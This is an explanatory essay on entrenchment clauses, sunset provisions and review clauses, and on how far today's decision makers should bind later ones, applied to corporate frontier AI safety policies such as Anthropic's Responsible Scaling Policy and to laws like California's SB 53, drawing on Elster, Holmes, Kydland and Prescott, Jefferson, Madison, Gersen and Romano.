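# Entrenchment clauses and sunset provisions in AI governance commitments

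## What it means to bind a future decision maker

An entrenchment clause makes a rule harder to change than the same body's ordinary rules, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date or event unless someone acts to renew it. Both raise the question of how far today's decision makers should bind later ones, which lawyers and political theorists have long debated, mainly for constitutions and statutes. The question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because company boards, legislatures and governments have made commitments about the safety of AI systems, and all of them will in time have new members or new opinions.

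Existing rules differ widely in how tightly they bind future decision makers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out its policy on catastrophic risks from AI in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. No outsider has to agree, and a change can take effect on the day the company publishes it. In 1994, the US Congress banned making and selling many semi-automatic weapons for civilian use. It wrote a ten-year limit into the statute and did not renew it, so the ban lapsed in September 2004. To remove the free speech guarantee from the US Constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress would ordinarily have to propose an amendment and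 three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it, so a president and a bare congressional majority who came to dislike the guarantee could not remove it on their own.

Any rule of this kind can be described by who may change it, what procedure they must follow, and whether it continues or lapses if nobody acts. The last of these is the rule's default.

### The clauses and what they change

Entrenchment changes the procedure for repealing a law. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) splits an entrenching statute into a rule P ("no bicycles in the park") and a rule R on how a legislature may repeal P, say only by two-thirds of both houses. Unless R also covers itself, a later majority could repeal R by a simple vote and then repeal P. Drafters do not always include this protection. In New Zealand, section 268 of the Electoral Act requires three-quarters of the House of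 Representatives, or a referendum, to change the voting age or the secret ballot. Section 268 does not protect itself, so a simple majority could legally repeal it first and then the provisions it covers. The most extreme form of entrenchment is the eternity clause, a constitutional provision that forbids certain amendments altogether.

Calling a rule "harder to change" requires a point of comparison. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes two that lawyers use. One is a more majoritarian way of making law, usually ordinary legislation. The other is how hard the rule was to create. The US Constitution is clearly entrenched compared with ordinary statutes, but less clearly so compared with its own adoption, which also took supermajorities. For AI commitments, the comparison with ordinary procedure is more useful, because a new board or legislature has to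 meet the current requirements for changing a commitment, however hard it was to adopt.

Some rules last without a clause that protects them from repeal. US Social Security, the public pension scheme, has no such legal protection, yet Levinson and Sachs treat it as a standard case of functional entrenchment, meaning durability that comes from organised beneficiaries, sunk costs or institutions. President Franklin D. Roosevelt intended this, and the scheme produced a large group of people with reason to defend it. Levinson and Sachs count a rule as entrenched only if a present majority would not pass it again but still cannot get rid of it. The law against homicide does not qualify, because it survives through continuing majority support.

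A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Statutes normally persist until a legislature repeals them, as Posner and Vermeule note, so a law's opponents must assemble a majority. A sunset clause shifts that work to the law's supporters. The same text can combine entrenchment with a sunset, because entrenchment changes the procedure for amending a rule while a sunset changes what happens if no one acts. For example, Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress prohibit the import of enslaved people. The bar then expired.

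A review clause is milder than an entrenchment clause or a sunset provision. It requires a rule to be re-examined by a certain time, but the rule stays in force unless the review leads to a change. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to review their published safety policies at least once a year, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests such models.

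An escape clause states a condition under which the bound party may stop complying. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it still has that lead, so the strength of the promise depends heavily on how honestly it judges.

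### Oneself, one's successors and one's rivals

The usual image for self-binding comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Precommitment, in this sense, means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Elster (2000) traces the political version to Spinoza, who wrote of kings instructing their judges to disregard royal commands that break established law. Its opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, gives passion, a change in preferences and time inconsistency as the reasons for self-binding. The methods include removing an option, making it more burdensome and attaching a delay to it.

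Time inconsistency, the least intuitive of these reasons, occurs when the plan that is best to announce is no longer the one the planner wants to carry out when the time comes. The legal scholar Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, repeats an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will construct no dams there. People see that the government will want to protect any houses built there, so they build, and the government then constructs the dams. The announcement fails, even though nobody is weak-willed or misinformed, because everyone can predict what the government will want later. A law against building on the plain would have solved the problem.

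Even binding one's own future decisions poses a problem. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the international relations scholar Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust when he gives them two contrary orders. In the myth the answer is easy because everybody knows what the Sirens do. But when a company relaxes a safety pledge three years after making it, observers may be unable to tell whether it has given in to temptation or learned something.

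Binding one's successors needs a different justification from binding oneself, because the people bound did not make the choice. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks what right a constitutional convention has to foreclose the consent of later generations if government rests on the consent of the governed. Under American constitutional law, one legislature generally may not bind the next through an ordinary statute. In 1879 the Supreme Court applied this principle to an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and found the entrenchment invalid. Posner and Vermeule think the principle has no good basis and that legislatures should be free to entrench statutes, which is a minority position among legal scholars.

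Often, though, a commitment is meant to bind somebody else. Elster's earlier work treated constitutions as self-binding, but in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound* he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

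England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 fits Seip's remark. Parliament took control of the Crown's finances and established an independent judiciary. According to the account Levinson reports, lenders then charged the government less interest because the monarch could no longer repudiate debts at will. England bound itself only if king and Parliament count as a single actor. The rival being bound may also be a successor, as in 1946, when Democrats in Congress, expecting to lose the presidency, passed procedural rules that made it harder for federal agencies to move away from New Deal policy.

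Each kind of binding therefore faces a different objection. Someone who binds themselves must have grounds for trusting their earlier judgement over their later one. Someone who binds a successor also needs a claim to authority over people who had no say. Someone who binds a rival may be grabbing power in the name of prudence, and Levinson concedes that such grabs are hard to distinguish from a community's legitimate commitments, in theory and in practice. Many AI commitments combine all three kinds. A board that adopts a safety policy restrains its own members, the directors who will replace them and, if the policy works, the managers who would rather ship a product sooner.

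### Who can alter an AI safety commitment

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. METR counted twelve companies with one in December 2025. The core is usually an if-then commitment that a stated safeguard will be in place if a model has a stated dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, with delay if necessary. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The earliest was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that it began with a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were missing, and that the company substantially rewrote it in February 2026. The companies keep the power to change these policies, and none of the twelve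 gives an outside body a veto. At Microsoft the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and at the Emirati firm G42 an executive committee approves them. The coding company Magic requires board approval, with advice from outside experts, to raise its risk thresholds. The passages METR quotes on updating from Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver promise revisions but don't name an approver.

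Statutes move only some of that power to legislatures. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but leaves much of the content to the developer. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. California's legislature can amend or repeal SB 53 by an ordinary bill, and the US Congress could pre-empt it, meaning override it with a federal law, without California's consent. In the European Union, a change to the AI Act needs a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

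A government that has joined an international agreement normally needs the consent of other parties to change the text, but it can often leave by giving formal notice and waiting for a set period. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 with roughly these rules. No higher authority enforces such promises, so, as Levinson explains, compliance has to rest on reputation, reciprocity and the prospect of future dealings. Governments may also sign treaties for domestic reasons, including to bind their successors. Some scholars, for example, see the World Trade Organization as a way for governments to make free trade harder for later domestic politics to reverse.

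The table below runs from rules that their makers can revoke at will to one that nobody may amend.

| Rule | Who may change it | By what procedure | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | The company's board | Proposal by two officers, board approval, consultation with the trust | Continues |
| US weapons ban of 1994 | Congress and the president | Ordinary statute | Lapsed after ten years |
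| SB 53 | California's legislature and governor; Congress by pre-emption | Ordinary statute | Continues |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The states that are parties | Joint agreement to amend; notice to leave | Continues |
| Free speech in the US Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states | Continues |
| Human dignity in Germany's Basic Law | Nobody, by amendment | None, short of replacing the constitution | Continues |

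This legal ordering is only approximate. A government that only wants to leave a treaty may find that easier than repealing a statute. The table also doesn't capture functional entrenchment. For example, a board may be free to rewrite its policy but hesitate because customers, staff or regulators have come to rely on it.

### Bind, expire or revise

One view is that core AI safety commitments should be hard to undo, because future decision makers will face commercial or political pressure that present ones can foresee. A second view is that these commitments should lapse unless the people then in charge renew them, because today's rules rest on guesses about a fast-moving technology, and nobody should be bound by an outdated guess just because it was never repealed. A third view is that the commitments should stay in force but remain open to change, with regular review and a procedure that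 makes each revision visible and reasoned.

Much of this disagreement is about values, in particular how much say the living owe to those who come after, but a surprising amount is about facts. If entrenched rules give way whenever a determined majority turns against them, binding reduces flexibility and gives little protection in return. The case for expiry depends on whether legislatures reconsider a law as its end date approaches, renew it without reading it, or let a useful one lapse through inattention. The case for revision depends on what companies and governments do with the freedom to revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a far quicker pace than the yearly review SB 53 requires. Defenders of revision will see a company learning as it goes, while defenders of binding will want to know whether the changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

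## The case for binding later decision makers

The oldest argument for binding later decision makers is that they will choose under worse conditions than the people who bind them. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to make him want to swim to their island, even though he will know as much then as he did before. If a safety board can foresee that its members or successors will have similarly distorted judgment, it has a reason to bind them while it is still calm.

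### What counts as binding oneself

Elster first set out this argument in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where Ulysses is the model of someone who knows he is weak and still gets the result a stronger person would have reached directly. Elster's conditions for self-binding are strict. The act must set something in motion in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count, and it must take less effort than resisting the temptation would.

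A smoker who sets off on a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes meets these conditions. So does one who tells his friends he is quitting, because he can then smoke only if he puts up with their sarcastic comments. Elster thought that making an option less attractive in this way was usually more practical than removing it, which tends to require too large a sacrifice. A company that publishes a safety policy is in roughly the same position as the smoker who has told his friends.

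The philosopher Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why Ulysses remains his own master even when tied to the mast. He identifies with his calm judgement and disowns the desire that the Sirens' song will produce, so the ropes help him to live by his own decisions. The crew does not rule him either, because his orders leave them nothing to decide.

### Limits that make decisions possible

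In Elster's argument, a limit is a remedy for weakness. Holmes thinks that perfectly rational people would want constitutional limits too. As Kis summarises his main point, a collection of individuals cannot act as a body until they settle on some procedure for making decisions. If the losers of every vote could reopen the question of how to vote, nothing would be settled. Framers who make the procedure hard to change therefore give later generations an ability to act together that they would otherwise lack. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which restricts how speakers use words but also lets others understand them.

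Holmes's general conclusion, quoted in a review on the legal site Jotwell, is that "limited government is, or can be, more powerful than unlimited government." In a review of Holmes's 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*, published under the same title, St. John contrasts this claim about usefulness with the more familiar liberal view that individual rights justify restraints on the majority whether or not those restraints help democracy work.

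Holmes argues in a later essay, *Can Constitutions Think?*, that because people in power dislike admitting mistakes, a good constitution gives other people the power to correct those mistakes. Governments often ask for looser constraints in an emergency. Holmes replies that this would make sense only if rulers made no mistakes in emergencies and had nothing to gain from criticism. His example is the US "war on terror" under George W. Bush, in which he thinks the executive escaped oversight and then acted on bad intelligence.

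For AI, this reasoning supports entrenching rules about who decides on a release, who sees the evidence of risk beforehand and who may object, since these rules help a later board or legislature decide well whatever it comes to believe. It gives much less support to entrenching a fixed list of forbidden capabilities, because such a list settles the substance of later decisions in advance.

### Why a sensible plan unravels

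Time inconsistency is a reason to bind later decision makers even if they have no weakness of will. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government that picks the best action at each moment will generally do worse than one that follows a rule, even when everyone agrees on what is good for society and the government knows how its actions will work out.

To see why, take two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things turn out for society. Citizens look ahead, so their first decision, given by a function X₁, depends on π₂ as well as π₁. Their second, given by X₂, depends on both policies and on x₁. By the time period two arrives, x₁ is fixed, and a government that is free to choose will pick the π₂ at which

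∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

In words, it adjusts its policy until a further small change would do no more good, counting both the direct effect and the effect on what citizens do in period two. Kydland and Prescott call this the consistent policy. A government that could fix π₂ at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of π₂, through expectations, on citizens' decisions in period one. The consistent policy is the best one only if the term is zero, which means either that citizens took no account of future policy or that their early decisions did not affect the outcome.

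Patents are as clear an example of the problem as the flood plain. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people seriously propose this because inventors would anticipate it and have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a later government weighs the entire future correctly, because nothing induces it to consider how expectations of its conduct shaped choices people have already made.

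The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, says that their research led many countries to reform their central banks from the early 1990s onward, and that these reforms arguably helped keep inflation low and stable. Central banks are a favourable case, however, because anyone can check the inflation rate, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI model came to causing a catastrophe.

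### A promise to hold back a model

The same logic applies to an AI developer's promise. The numbers in this example are invented. A company announces that it will hold back any model that fails a safety test. Large clients then decide whether to sign contracts worth 40 to the company, which they pay for in advance. The clients benefit from signing if the company keeps its word, but would rather not sign if it is going to release failed models. The next model has a one-in-five chance of failing. Releasing a failed model would earn the company 100, after accounting for its own legal risks, and holding it back would earn nothing.

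Keeping the promise costs the company 20 on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of forgoing 100. The contracts are worth 40, so the company gains 20 by making a promise it is certain to keep. But suppose the clients have signed and the model then fails. The company has the 40 whatever it does next, and releasing the model brings in another 100, so it will revise its policy if it can. The clients can foresee this, so they don't sign, and the promise earns the company nothing.

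A penalty for breaking the promise changes the result only if it is large enough. The table gives the company's average gain compared with making no promise.

| Promise | Do clients sign? | If the model fails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable, and clients are naive | Yes | Company releases it | 40 |
| Revocable, and clients look ahead | No | Company releases it | 0 |
| Penalty of 60 for release | No | Company releases it and pays | −12 |
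| Penalty of 120 for release | Yes | Company holds it back | 20 |

With a penalty of 60, the company does worse than if it had said nothing. It would still release the model, so the clients stay away, and it has a one-in-five chance of incurring the penalty. The penalty can be a fine, but it can also be lost customers, departing staff or public embarrassment, like that of the smoker with sarcastic friends. The total must exceed the gain from release at the moment of failure. If a more capable model would earn 300, a penalty of 120 would no longer deter the company.

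Kydland and Prescott's government wants what its citizens want, but the company in the example also wants profits, which gives the public another, more ordinary reason to restrain it. The example also assumes that the test is right. If the company discovered after the failure that the test was faulty, a release might be better for everyone. Kydland and Prescott's framework allows a rule to depend on events, so the promise could include an exception for a faulty test, but its drafters can only write exceptions for events they have thought of.

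### Pressure and irreversible harm

The gain from releasing a model is likely to rise with the danger. A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities because it can do more than earlier models could, and much of what makes it dangerous also makes it valuable. For example, a model that can guide a novice through difficult laboratory work is also useful to honest biologists. A company that holds back its best model may also lose its lead to a competitor that doesn't. A safeguard that depends on the company's willingness to give up these gains is therefore most likely to fail for the most dangerous models.

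Some critics think competitive pressure has already weakened AI companies' commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Ruben Bloom, a critic of the company, then said he had predicted years earlier that such pressure would erode these commitments. The change fits his prediction but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic also gave other reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change within the company, argues that the old promises were badly designed and that nobody yet knows enough to write rigid ones well.

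Competition also weakens the case for a company to bind itself alone. If a less careful rival would release an equally dangerous model a few months later, one company's restraint may add little safety. In remarks that thezvi quotes, the AI researcher known as davidad similarly argued that voluntary slowdowns were a good idea in 2024, when they could plausibly have led to an agreement among many parties, but stopped being one when that prospect faded. This is an argument against unilateral promises. If anything, it strengthens the case for a law or treaty that binds all the competitors, because each company could then hold back without losing ground to the others.

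The other reason specific to AI is that some harms are permanent. A company that delays a safe model by mistake can release it next month. If it releases a dangerous one, thieves may copy the weights (the model's numerical parameters), and nobody can recall the copies. Someone may also use the model to engineer a disease, and nobody can undo the deaths. When a board can't tell which mistake it is about to make, it should lean towards the one it can reverse. Delay is not always reversible, though, since a rival may use the time to build a lead that the cautious company never closes.

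Entrenchment is justified only if a later board's decision would be irreversible and commercial pressure will push the board towards the wrong choice. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because a clear-headed board would see that the harm was permanent and act accordingly.

### Whether a revocable pledge is a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy "binds them to a mast". He also points to an earlier exchange, reproduced by thezvi, in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but Habryka says people who warned that the company would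 do so were often dismissed or insulted. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were and did not claim they would never move.

Habryka and other critics on LessWrong concluded in 2026 that a company has not committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Whether it pauses then depends on whether its leaders still think a pause is wise when the time comes, just as it would if they had published nothing. In the example, clients who look ahead ignore the revocable promise for the same reason.

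thezvi writes that people relied on Anthropic's promises, and that some had earlier made major life decisions because they believed the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They resemble the naive clients in the first row of the table, who don't look ahead and whose trust the company keeps even after it changes its mind. Habryka thinks Anthropic benefited from this kind of trust, because the apparent commitment made it socially acceptable for its staff to work there.

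Habryka's argument does not necessarily support entrenchment. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he wants people to hold the company to account for breaking its promise. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but thinks stopping merely because of the old policy would be a mistake. A company that accepts his reasoning could give up the power to revoke its promise, or keep that power and stop calling the promise a commitment.

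A revocable pledge still constrains its maker somewhat, because breaking it has consequences, as the coverage of Anthropic's change showed. Even thezvi believes that the company's "softly binding" promises did good while it treated breaking them as a serious matter. But such a pledge holds only while the gain from breaking it is small. That gain is likely to be largest for the most dangerous models, so most of the case for binding still stands.

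### Citizens who disagree

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of constitutional precommitment, and Kis sets out his objections and tries to answer them. Waldron argues that a democracy is unlike Ulysses, a single man who is sane before the Sirens' song and mad during it, because it consists of many people who disagree in good faith both when they adopt a rule and when they reconsider it. When a new majority rejects an old rule, the balance of opinion has changed, and Waldron sees no reason to treat the old majority's view as the community's true will and the new one's as a lapse. A compulsory delay before the vote would guard against a passing panic and leave majority rule intact.

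Waldron also denies that Holmes is describing precommitment, because a community that settles on a voting procedure accepts whatever result it gives, while Ulysses ruled out one particular act. He argues that constitutional judges also differ from Ulysses's crew, who followed an exact order. Judges must interpret abstract principles, so the community has handed over part of its power to decide. Waldron compares judges to a friend who takes a drinker's car keys and must then decide for himself when to return them.

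Kis accepts that communities differ from Ulysses in these ways but denies that the differences defeat precommitment. He argues that people can have good reason to bind themselves if one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions, even if they don't believe they are wiser now than they will be later. Kis also points out that Waldron's objections would rule out government by elected representatives, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny minority of the citizens, sometimes vote against what most citizens want, and take no binding instructions.

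Applied to an AI company, Kis's reply would mean comparing ways of deciding on a release. Defenders of binding can argue that a decision is more likely to be right if it requires the consent of somebody with no financial stake in the launch, without claiming that this year's directors are wiser than next year's. That is plausible, but it depends on outsiders who understand the technology well enough to judge, and people could reasonably disagree about who qualifies.

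Waldron's suggested delay would work well against a rushed launch but would do little against a race that goes on for years, since the pressure would still be there when the delay ran out. But pressure that lasts for years is also hard to tell apart from a considered change of mind. If three successive legislatures vote to loosen a safety rule, its defenders may blame the industry's influence, and its opponents may say that voters have decided to accept more risk. Waldron's objection is therefore strongest against statutes and constitutions, and much weaker against company policies, because directors do not represent the many people who would bear the risk of a bad release.

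### Binding other people

Elster came to share part of this scepticism. By 2000 he thought that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, and in *Ulysses Unbound* he explained why his earlier comparison between individuals and societies had misled him. Part of an individual can plan ahead and restrain the impulsive part. Society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", and no group within it has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. He also doubted whether a society could bind itself at all. Ulysses had a crew to hold him, but a society has no outside enforcer except some international institutions, which can only make a breach less attractive.

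Elster's concession damages the argument from weakness of will more than it damages the other arguments. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning involves no divided self, and Holmes's argument concerns what people need in order to act together. Binding others also needs no special justification when they would impose serious risks on third parties. Laws against dumping poison in rivers bind future factory owners, and nobody defends them as a form of self-control. The remaining difficulty is justifying authority over later legislatures, whose members have as good a claim to speak for the public as the people who made the rule had.

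His doubt about enforcement applies less to companies than to governments, because outside bodies can hold a company to its commitments. A company can sign a contract that courts will enforce, give a veto to a body it does not control, or support a law that removes its freedom to change course. Anthropic chose to keep the power to rewrite its own policy, and another company could choose otherwise. A legislature has no comparable outside enforcer. Levinson calls this the positive puzzle of constitutional commitment and asks what could bind a political community as the ropes bound Ulysses.

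## The case for commitments that expire

Jefferson rejected an assumption behind the arguments for binding, that the people who make a rule have some authority over those who inherit it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), a letter written from Paris early in the French Revolution, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it yields without owning it. Each generation may therefore use the earth while it lives but cannot burden it for any longer.

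### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson began with debt. If a man's debts could stay attached to his land after he died, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs often pay their parents' debts, but only because the law of their society requires it. Jefferson compared two successive generations to two independent nations, which have no such law above them.

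To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that everyone was born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he let the term run from the date of a contract until most of the adults alive on that date had died. He took his death rates from a table by the French naturalist Buffon. In a society with those rates and a constant number of births, half of the people over 21 on any date would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. Because the number of adults stays constant, this is also when those who could have consented to the contract become a minority of living adults.

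He then extended the limit from debts to constitutions and laws, writing that they naturally expire after 19 years and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right."

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law doesn't leave a later generation as free as an expiry date would, because the majority can't always get its way fairly and without obstruction. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions, bribery and private interests get in the way. This part of the letter has aged better than the mortality table because it doesn't depend on one generation replacing another. A law can become hard to repeal within a couple of years if an organised group profits from it.

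### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison called Jefferson's idea a great one but disputed much of it. He argued that a constitution that came up for renewal every 19 years would lose the respect people give to old institutions. Each revision would create new factions, and if society failed to act in time, it would have no government.

Madison also thought Jefferson had misdescribed what the living inherit. He argued that they have a free claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for the improvements the dead have made. Some debts, such as those incurred to repel a conquest, benefit the unborn as well as the living. Others mainly benefit posterity, and Madison thought the existing debt of the United States might be one of these. Either kind may take more than nineteen years to repay. Madison asked only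 that a generation not leave its successors debts greater than the benefits it gave them. A safety rule meant to prevent permanent harm would easily pass this test if it worked, since much of its benefit would go to people who had no part in making it.

Madison's objection to expiry for ordinary laws was practical. Most property rights depend on statutes, so they would vanish if the legislature didn't renew those statutes in time, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. Madison noticed that the obstacles to repeal Jefferson had pointed to would also block renewal. Even if the legislature always renewed in time, the risk of a lapse would lower the value of property and discourage steady work.

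Madison preferred the doctrine of tacit consent, under which people accept a law if they leave it in place without objecting. He argued that even majority rule depends on this doctrine, because otherwise each person who came of age would have to agree expressly to be bound by the majority. But silence is good evidence of consent only if people could have changed the law, and Jefferson complained that often they could not.

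Madison accepted end dates for some laws. He hoped that Jefferson's principle would serve as a "salutary curb" on a generation tempted to burden its successors. According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Madison had also persuaded the First Congress to put an end date on its law on import duties, arguing that a permanent revenue law offended republican principles. He and Jefferson therefore disagreed less about particular laws than about laws in general, which leaves open which laws should expire.

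### What an end date changes

Gersen argues that legislatures should normally use temporary laws for newly recognised risks. He first considers how much effort lawmaking takes. A sunset requires a law's supporters to win a second time to keep it, which is almost always harder than blocking a repeal. But opponents don't need to spend much effort attacking a law that will soon lapse, so Gersen finds no general reason to think that temporary laws take more effort overall.

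He is more confident that a temporary law is easier to pass in the first place. An invented example shows why. Suppose a law would cost an industry 10 a year, and the industry gives each year's cost 90% of the weight of the year before. A permanent law then costs it

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100,

while a law that lapses after five years costs it

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 41.

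Gersen uses this arithmetic for the benefits of a law, but it works equally well for the losses. The industry has less than half as much reason to fight the temporary version as the permanent one. But if it expects an even chance that the legislature will later make the law permanent, its expected cost rises to about 70, so an end date is a smaller concession when everyone expects renewal.

The second vote also lets legislators use what they have learned since the first. Gersen thinks this is valuable when the first decision is likely to be wrong. He accepts that entrenchment may be the better strategy when the first decision is likely to be right, because a second vote takes effort and gives opponents another chance to defeat the measure. His disagreement with the defenders of binding is thus partly about how much a legislature knows when it first acts.

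Gersen also expects end dates to make lobbyists more honest. Companies often know more than legislators, as AI developers do about their own models, but a company that must seek renewal risks punishment if it has exaggerated. His own case study fits this poorly. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Supporters argued that insurers could price hurricanes and earthquakes but not terrorism. The industry had asked three earlier Congresses for similar federal help with natural disasters, but those requests received little attention in the hearings. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of his theory, though he adds that the short term at least left time to collect better information.

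A temporary law can also produce misleading evidence. If companies expect a rule to lapse, they may put off costly changes, and legislators may then see little effect and drop a rule that would have worked had it been permanent. Gersen concludes that temporary laws are most informative when the new knowledge comes from outside sources, such as scientific research. By this reasoning, an end date on an AI law would help legislators take account of new research on what models can do, but it would be a poor way to find out how much companies would spend on security under a permanent rule.

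The legal scholar Kysar (2011) rejects the informational argument, denying that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen himself concedes that legislators may ignore what they have learned, so resolving the dispute depends on how they have behaved when laws reached their end dates.

### Laws written in a crisis

The argument for precommitment assumes that people bind themselves while they are calm, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. But legislators who respond to a new danger often act just after a disaster has frightened them and their voters. Later decision makers may be calmer, in which case the same argument favors letting the commitment expire so that they can reconsider it.

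Gersen notes that people tend to overestimate vivid and recent risks. But the public may have underestimated the same risk before a disaster drew attention to it, so he doesn't conclude that legislators should wait. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide on a long-term commitment after the fear has subsided.

The best-developed version of this argument concerns finance. The legal scholar Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that most major financial laws follow a crisis. Legislators who want to be re-elected must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they take up proposals drafted for other purposes. Her main examples are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors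 to vouch for companies' internal controls. According to Romano, Congress copied this rule from a 1991 banking law without asking what it would cost companies of different sizes.

Such mistakes are hard to correct. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the auditing rule, and decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, although Romano sees substantial agreement that both laws had serious problems. She attributes these delays to the many points in the American system where someone can block a bill.

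Romano doesn't think experts working in calmer conditions would have avoided the problem. Central bankers and bank regulators negotiated the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, over many years and with little media pressure. In her view, the rules still made the financial crisis worse because they encouraged banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets. Banks change their behaviour in response to regulation, often in ways that regulators cannot predict. The case for expiry therefore applies to any field that changes quickly, as well as to laws passed in a panic. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) restates the case in this broader form, contrasting crisis laws that are hard to change with markets that keep innovating.

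She proposes reviewing a law five to six years after it passes and letting it expire if Congress does not re-enact it. An end date alone would not be enough, because legislators may have lost interest by then and may renew the law without much thought. She would have the original statute set the criteria for judging it. For Dodd-Frank, the criteria would include whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts, with its own budget and the power to obtain information from companies and regulators, would recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the committees in Congress failed to act on the recommendation in time, the full House and Senate would automatically vote on it.

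Congress seldom attaches end dates to financial laws, and Romano thinks the reasons are mostly political. The majority that passes a law does not want to hand control of it to a later Congress, and legislators like to see their work as a landmark. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which expanded police and surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, did include a sunset. Romano attributes this to the fact that members of both parties were uneasy about those powers and party discipline alone could not guarantee passage. This fits Gersen's claim that an end date makes a law easier to pass.

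### Who turns up for the renewal

Romano had made a similar proposal in 2005. John Coffee, a scholar of securities law, criticised it in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He describes a cycle in which a crisis produces reform, then regulators implement it half-heartedly, enforcement slackens and legislators gradually weaken the law. A crisis briefly gives ordinary investors influence in Congress, but they are dispersed and lose it when public attention fades, while the financial industry remains organised. A compulsory review several years later would therefore take place when the industry has more influence than investors. Coffee thinks agencies usually correct the real flaws in crisis laws fairly quickly, so the greater danger is too little reform.

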